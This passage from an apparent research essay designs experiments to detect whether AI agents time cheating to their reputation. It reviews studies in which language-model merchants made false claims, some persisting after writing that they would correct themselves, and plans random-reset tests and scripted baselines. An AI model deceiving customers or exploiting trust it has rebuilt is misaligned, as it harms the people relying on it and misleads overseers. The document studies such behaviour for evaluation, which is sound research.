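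Yang and colleagues compared four versions of this market with four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first version, merchants faced no penalty and received no extra messages. In the second, there was still no penalty, but merchants sometimes received a neutral note asking them to review their work. The other two versions had the penalty, one with the neutral note and the other with a warning. The warning, sent after a merchant's reputation fell, said that reputation and sales had dropped and told the merchant to undo whatever it had changed in its last listing.

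Comparing the two versions with the neutral note directly tests whether reputation affects cheating. Merchants' reputations stayed high without the penalty, but with it, false claims damaged their reputations and reduced their sales. The share of false claims was almost the same in both versions. If these models had been timing their cheating to their reputation, merchants with good reputations should have made more false claims than those with damaged ones. The comparison uses averages and covers only a few rounds, but it comes closer than any other experiment in this section to varying reputation while keeping the instructions the same.

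The warning had a much larger effect. In a version where it stayed in the prompt permanently after a merchant's first fall in sales, it cut the share of false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because merchants lied less once lying reduced their sales. But the warning also told merchants what to do, and no version gave it to merchants whose sales had not fallen. The merchants who lied less may have just been following the instruction, especially since losing sales without the warning barely changed their behavior.

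When the prompt explained in every round that false claims would lead to complaints and lost sales, many merchants wrote that they should correct themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still false. This mismatch between what merchants wrote and what they did is another reason to be careful with the interview answers in TruthMarketTwin. Yang and colleagues also told some merchants that the penalty rule tolerated some complaints, without giving the exact level, and asked them to keep complaints just below it. The merchants overshot, making false claims at rates of 47% to 77%, and ruined their reputations.

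The apparent cycle arose when the warning appeared only in the round after a merchant's reputation fell. Merchants removed their false claims and their reputations recovered. The warning then disappeared, the false claims returned, and their reputations fell again. To an outside observer, this looks like good conduct, recovery and renewed exploitation, much like Bob's dealings with Carol.

These merchants relapsed because their prompts no longer included the warning to hold back, whereas Bob cheated again because Carol trusted him again. The warning appeared after a recent fall in reputation, whatever its level, so a merchant with an excellent reputation that had just slipped a little would receive it, while one with a poor but improving reputation would not. When the warning stayed in place, the relapses stopped, and false claims held steady at about 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama, even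 though both merchants had regained reputations they could have exploited.

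## What experiment would detect such cycles reliably?

In Yang and colleagues' study, the warning disappeared from the merchants' prompts just as their reputations recovered, so either change could have brought the false claims back. To find out which one did, an experimenter would have to change a merchant's reputation while keeping its instructions and past conduct the same. None of the studies described so far set an agent's own reputation in this way, although economists and statisticians already have most of the methods needed.

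An agent's reputation and its past conduct go together so closely in an ordinary market that watching more games would not separate their effects. An experiment would have to vary the two independently. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) illustrates this with two agents trained to find a reward pill in a T-shaped maze. One trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The other trained on every combination. Both could solve the mazes with the fixed pairing, but the first had learned to go by the floor. Its behavior in familiar mazes did not reveal this, so the researchers had to vary the floor and the pill independently.

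### A market where the cycle pays only sometimes

An experiment can detect a build-then-exploit cycle only if the agent sees its own reputation, that reputation affects how many partners choose it, and the cycle is profitable. The experiment also needs conditions in which the cycle is unprofitable, to show whether the agent responds to incentives or cycles regardless of them.

The earlier worked model can supply all of this with small changes. The agent is a seller, and the program calculates its public score from 0 to 4. As before, a score of $s$ brings $s+1$ customers, and the seller earns 1 point per customer by serving them honestly or $t$ points per customer by cheating, which resets its score to zero.

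At score zero, the seller's only customer places a trial order, and cheating on it earns nothing extra. Without this rule, a seller that could gain a lot from cheating and could rebuild its score only slowly would do best to stay at zero and keep cheating that customer.

Half of the runs use a short record, in which four honest rounds restore a full score, and half use a long record, in which it takes twelve. The temptation $t$ is 2 in some runs and 4 in others.

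The experiment has two other features that affect these incentives. In half of the runs the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, and in all of them the program has a 10% chance of resetting the score at random before each round. With the random ending, the effect of a seller's conduct on its score therefore lasts into the next round with probability $q = 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$. Cheating at a full score and then rebuilding beats steady honesty under the short record when

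$$5(t-1) > 4q+3q^2+2q^3+q^4 \approx 8.0,$$

which means that $t$ must exceed about 2.6. Under the long record each of these losses lasts three rounds instead of one, and the threshold rises to about 4.6. The most profitable policy is then:

| Points per cheated customer | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Honesty | Honesty |
| 4 | Build, exploit and rebuild | Honesty |

If the seller knows when the game will end, it also gains by cheating in the last round under all four combinations.

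The cleanest test of incentives compares the two temptations under the short record, because record length may affect language models for reasons unrelated to incentives. Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation tended to work better when players saw fewer past rounds, the opposite of what they had expected.

### Setting the score at random

The program resets a score by changing it to 1 or 4 with equal probability. The seller's initial instructions include a warning that this can happen. Customers see only the new score and respond to it as they would to an earned one. A run of 100 rounds contains about ten resets.

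Without resets, a seller's score under the short record is the number of honest rounds since it last cheated, up to four. A seller that cheats whenever its score reaches 4 therefore makes the same moves as one that cheats every fifth round without looking at its score. If the program resets both sellers' scores to 4 just after they cheat, the seller that watches its score cheats again immediately, while the one with the fixed rhythm serves customers honestly for the next four rounds.

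A higher score also brings more customers, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the score and the number of customers. Keeping the number of customers fixed would remove the seller's reason for building a reputation.

With a language model, the program can make the comparison even closer by copying the conversation at each reset. It shows one copy a score of 1 and the other a score of 4, asks both for a move, and continues with one copy chosen at random. The two decisions then have exactly the same history. Both are moves in the game, whereas Lei and colleagues asked their sellers a leading hypothetical question.

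Economists have used a similar method with people. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) had 180 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after the other. In the main version, the second player chose a move for each of four cases, depending on whether the first player cooperated and whether the round was the last. Second players who returned cooperation in every round except the last were cooperating for future gain, while those who returned it even in the last round had another motive. Most of the cooperation was for future gain. Players behaved much the same in control games without these conditional choices, so the method did not seem to change behavior.

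Two other experiments come close to what is needed. *SODE* (2026) gave language models a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and +5. It varied whether the model's choice would go on a public record, but not the model's own score. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), only half of the participants could build a reputation at any one time. People helped others even when they could not gain a reputation, but the chance to gain one substantially affected their decisions.

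The seller experiment could include a similar check in a separate set of runs by announcing that sales in certain rounds will not affect the score. A seller that is honest only to protect its score would cheat in those rounds. A seller that stayed honest even in those rounds probably fails to cycle elsewhere because it is generally reluctant to cheat.

### Two endings of the same expected length

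In half of the runs, the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, and the seller sees how many remain. In the other half, the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, which gives the same expected length. The instructions state that chance, because if they only hid the last round, the seller would have to guess how likely the game was to continue.

This comparison follows *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), in which 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas. Some students knew the number of rounds in advance. For others, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. With a three-in-four chance of continuing, a game lasted four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with games of exactly four rounds.

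| Round | Cooperation, known end after four rounds | Cooperation, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

The large gap in the fourth round shows the effect of knowing that a round is the last. Game length alone does not explain the smaller gap in the first round, because both groups could expect the same number of rounds. In another experiment, Dal Bó checked whether people overestimated the length of a random game, and about 93% of their estimates were correct or too low. Experimenters could ask a language model the same question after the game, when the answer can no longer affect its moves.

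With a random ending, some games would stop after a few rounds and others would run for several hundred. The program can instead play 100 rounds in every case and reveal only afterwards whether the game had already stopped. Rounds after the stopping point earn nothing, but the seller doesn't know whether that point has passed, so it should treat every round as though it counts. Every run then supplies the same number of decisions, and round 100 of the random game can be compared with the known last round.

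### Testing a finished policy

A reinforcement learner must finish training before the test, when the experimenter fixes its weights and turns off its random exploratory moves. Training must include the resets, because otherwise a seller that learned to be honest would rarely have experienced a low score. The learner's discount factor, which sets how much it values future rewards, must also be high enough. In the worked model, a learner with too low a discount factor did best by cheating in every round.

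Agents trained by the same method from different random starting weights might behave differently. To draw conclusions about the method, the experimenter therefore needs to train many agents separately and count each as one run. Repeating the test on a single agent would show only how that agent behaves.

With language models, the main danger is a prompt that suggests the answer. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example of telling a model that defecting is a great strategy, which would probably bias the results. But that study's prompt called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, and a model that recognises the game may play a strategy from its training data. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this by calling the moves blue and yellow across 100 rounds. Its prompt also told models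 they could use a mixed strategy, choosing moves partly at random. In a test for cycles, that advice could produce the noise that the experimenter is trying to rule out.

The seller experiment would use eight cover stories, such as a flour mill, a courier and a repair shop, with neutral names for the two ways of serving customers. It would switch the order of the options between runs and avoid words such as "reputation", "trust" and "cheat". The rules would state in sentences what each option earns and how it changes the score, without suggesting how to use that information. They would not use a table because Affonso cites earlier work in which payoffs in a table distorted models' choices more than payoffs described in words.

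The seller's goal would also stay the same in every condition, because a one-sentence goal greatly affected the honesty of Erlei and Meub's experts. "Earn as many points as you can" would test whether a model can find the cycle. To test whether it cycles without being told to pursue profit, the experimenter would need another set of runs with no stated goal.

Scripted customers keep the sellers' circumstances comparable. Affonso used scripted opponents for the same reason. Dal Bó, however, criticizes earlier experiments in which the experimenter played a fixed strategy, because this may influence the other player's behavior. A cycle found with scripted customers would need a further test with customers who can learn.

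### A model of when the seller cheats

To identify retaliation, the experiment needs customers who sometimes misbehave. They underpay in a random tenth of rounds, and the seller loses one point each time. The seller observes the underpayment before its next move.

The analysis then estimates the seller's hazard of cheating, which is the chance that it cheats in a given round if it has not done so since its last betrayal. Steele and Washbrook (2013), in *Discrete-time Event History Analysis*, explain the hazard with the example of people's first live-in partner. Of those who were still without one on their 20th birthday, 13% found one before they turned 21, so the hazard at age 20 was 0.13. Their method gives each person one row of data for each year. Here, each seller has one row for each round, and the count starts again whenever it cheats. If $h_{it}$ is seller $i$'s hazard in round $t$,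 the model is

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}}=\alpha+\beta_S S_{it}+\beta_L L_{it}+\beta_P P_{it}+\beta_G G_{it}+\beta_E E_{it}+u_i.$$

$S$ is the seller's score, and $P$ is 1 if customers underpaid in the previous round and 0 otherwise. $L$ marks the last few rounds before a known end. Each of these rounds has its own effect, because a linear trend over 100 rounds could miss a sudden change in the final one. $G$ is the number of rounds since the seller last cheated, and $E$ is the number of rounds played so far. A positive coefficient means cheating becomes more likely as that quantity rises. The last term, $u_i$, lets some sellers be more dishonest than others throughout.

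Ignoring such differences can hide a cycle. Suppose half of the sellers cheat whenever they can and the other half never cheat. The dishonest sellers have low scores and the honest ones have full scores, so the raw data show cheating only at low scores. Adding a few sellers that cheat at full scores would barely change this pattern.

Including $u_i$ does not fully solve this problem, because the standard model assumes that a seller's general dishonesty is unrelated to its score, but in an ordinary market dishonesty lowers the score. A reset removes that connection, so the main estimate of $\beta_S$ should use only rounds in which the program has just reset the score.

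If a seller always cheats at a score of 4 and never at 1, the best estimate of $\beta_S$ is infinite. The experimenter should also report the two cheating rates and test the difference between them by shuffling the reset scores thousands of times within each run. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers have already used hazard models to study language models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) analysed 84,540 games in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied when models abandoned a correct answer under repeated challenges, using measures that changed during the conversation. Both studies stopped following the model after its first failure, so neither could show whether it would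 recover and fail again.

### What the rival explanations predict

Different causes of cheating should leave different patterns in the estimates.

| Explanation | Effect of a higher score set at random | Other effects on cheating | What follows a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle timed to reputation | More cheating | None needed | Honesty until the score recovers, then another betrayal |
| Retaliation | None | Rises after underpayment | Honesty until customers underpay again |
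| Exploration noise | None | None | The same chance of cheating as before |
| Forgetting | None | Rises with rounds played, under both endings | More cheating unless something reminds the seller |
| Constant dishonesty | None | None | More cheating immediately |
| End-of-game defection | None | Rises only near a known end | Little or no time to rebuild |

Forgetting means that an instruction or an earlier commitment loses its influence as the conversation grows. In a game of known length, the conversation is longest when the end is near, so forgetting and end-of-game defection can look alike. The random ending separates them, because a forgetful seller becomes less honest even when it cannot predict the end. Repeating the instructions in every round should reduce forgetting but would not remove a planned betrayal.

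Turning exploration off should remove exploration noise from a reinforcement learner's moves. A language model's moves may still vary because the program samples its answers at random. Experimenters should record absent or unreadable answers as missing data, since Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that recording them as defections had created a false decline in cooperation.

Experimenters should not use the seller's written reasons to decide between these explanations. When Bogdanov and colleagues told agents to act as children, 54% of the reasons the agents gave for taking the early reward were about impulse or craving. Agents told to act as older people mostly gave reasons about costs and benefits (64%). The models evidently wrote explanations to suit the assigned role, and those explanations may not give the actual cause of the decision.

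An experiment would also need to show another betrayal after the partner's trust has returned, because a return to honest behavior alone does not establish a cycle. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), one model exploited a cooperative partner and then went back to cooperating, but its stated reasons were that it was copying its partner's cooperation and showing remorse.

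A seller therefore shows a reputation-timed cycle only if it cheats more when the program sets its score high, becomes honest after cheating, and cheats again once its score has recovered. If it does this only with the strong temptation and the short record, it is also responding to whether the cycle is profitable.

### Scripts that the test must catch or clear

Before testing any model, the experimenter should run the whole analysis on simple programs whose rules are known. The table gives their expected behavior under the short record.

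| Script | Cheats after a reset to 1 | Cheats after a reset to 4 | Betrayals followed by at least four honest rounds, in runs without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycler: cheats only at a score of 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed rhythm: cheats every fifth round | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Random defector: cheats with probability 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Retaliator: cheats only after underpayment | 10% | 10% | 66% |

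The last column shows how misleading a sequence of moves can be. The random defector cheats about 20 times in 100 rounds, as often as the cycler does without resets, and about eight of those betrayals happen by chance to be followed by a full recovery. The retaliator looks even more like a cycler, because customers seldom underpay twice within a few rounds. Setting the scores at random shows that neither is a cycler.

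The fixed-rhythm seller does build, exploit and rebuild, but it doesn't respond to its reputation. The model should show an effect of the number of rounds since the seller's last betrayal ($\beta_G$) and no effect of the score. Salehi-Abari and White's original con artist, which cooperated a fixed number of times between betrayals, would produce the same result.

Scripts need very little compute, so the experimenter can simulate the complete study 1,000 times with each one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should mislabel the random defector as a cycler in about 50 of its 1,000 studies, and the same goes for the retaliator. The test should also detect weak cyclers, since a real model may follow the pattern only loosely. If a scripted seller cheats 10% of the time at a low score and 20% at a high one, a suitable target is to detect it in at least 800 of its 1,000 studies.

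### Checking the result with strategy frequency estimation

Experimental economists often use another method to infer how people play repeated games. In strategy frequency estimation, the researcher lists candidate strategies and estimates what share of the players follow each one. Players can make mistakes, called trembles, with probability $\varepsilon$. If a player makes $T$ moves and $f_k$ of them match strategy $k$, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

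$$(1-\varepsilon)^{f_k}\,\varepsilon^{\,T-f_k}.$$

The method finds the mixture of strategies that best explains everybody's moves.

*Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, an undated textbook chapter by Bland, applies this method to a 2011 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The six candidate strategies include always defecting, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and the grim strategy, which defects forever after any defection. Bland estimates that 83% of people always defected when games had a one-in-two chance of continuing after each round and cooperation paid poorly. With a three-in-four chance and a higher reward for cooperation, an estimated 2% always defected and 46% played tit-for-tat, the most common strategy.

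None of the six candidate strategies is a cycler, so the method would misclassify one. Suppose a seller repeatedly serves honest customers well four times and then cheats. Its moves match "always cooperate" 80% of the time, and they match tit-for-tat equally well because the customers never cheat. The method would classify the seller as cooperative with a 20% tremble, treating every betrayal as a mistake. If the candidates included this cycle, it would match every move.

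The list should therefore contain the cycler, the fixed rhythm, the retaliator and an end-of-game defector. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which estimated how people played repeated games with AI partners, kept its list short because having many candidates and few moves per player can lead to overfitting. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applied the method to language models with a set of classic tournament strategies. Runs of 100 rounds allow a somewhat longer list, though the list must still include the strategy the agent is using.

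Some strategies also produce identical moves until something unusual happens. Dal Bó points out that two people who cooperate in every round could each be playing "always cooperate" or the grim strategy. The random underpayments in the seller experiment would distinguish those two strategies, just as the resets distinguish the cycler from the fixed rhythm.

The usual version of the method assumes that all players tremble (depart from their strategy at random) equally often, which is a poor assumption when some reinforcement learners act more randomly than others. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) allows the tremble rate to differ between players. Even then, the method finds only the best description among the candidate strategies. The randomly set scores provide more direct evidence that reputation causes the cheating.

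### How many runs are enough

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference between cheating 10% of the time in one condition and 20% in another. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of independent decisions needed in each condition is

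$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}=196.$$

But decisions from the same run are not independent. A seller that is unusually dishonest in one round will probably be dishonest in others, because the same weights or the same conversation produce its decisions. If each run has $m$ decisions with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten decisions per run and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Each condition then needs about 725 decisions, or 73 runs.

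The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, which a pilot study should check. At 0.1 the experiment would need 38 runs per condition, and at 0.5 it would need 108. The number of resets also varies by chance from run to run, which raises the requirement at 0.3 from 73 runs to about 78. Eighty runs per condition would cover this and allow ten for each of the eight cover stories. With only eight stories, however, the experiment would provide little evidence about how models behave in very different settings.

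These figures apply when whole runs receive different conditions, such as a strong or a weak temptation. Comparing high and low scores takes fewer runs, because every run contains both and a seller's general dishonesty affects both rates. With the same correlation and about five resets to each score, 28 runs would be enough. Showing that a ten-point difference between scores appears under the strong temptation but not the weak one would take about 48 runs for each temptation.

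Detecting defection timed to the end takes more runs, because each game has only one last round. Comparing that round with round 100 of the game with a random ending takes 196 runs of each kind. The experiment has eight conditions, which combine two temptations, two record lengths and two endings. The four conditions with a known end provide 320 last rounds in total, enough for an overall comparison but not for a separate one in each condition.

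Longer runs would not make up for having few of them. If decisions in the same run have a correlation of 0.3, even an endless run contains no more information than $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, independent decisions. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) used three runs of 50 steps for each version of a simulated used-car market. That may have been enough for its purpose, since the researchers planted the deceptive sellers and studied how well buyers avoided them. In a test for cycles with the same correlation, three runs would contain no more information than ten independent decisions.

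The full experiment is large, with 640 runs and 64,000 rounds for each language model, but Bogdanov and colleagues collected more than 84,000 games of up to 20 steps each across eight models.
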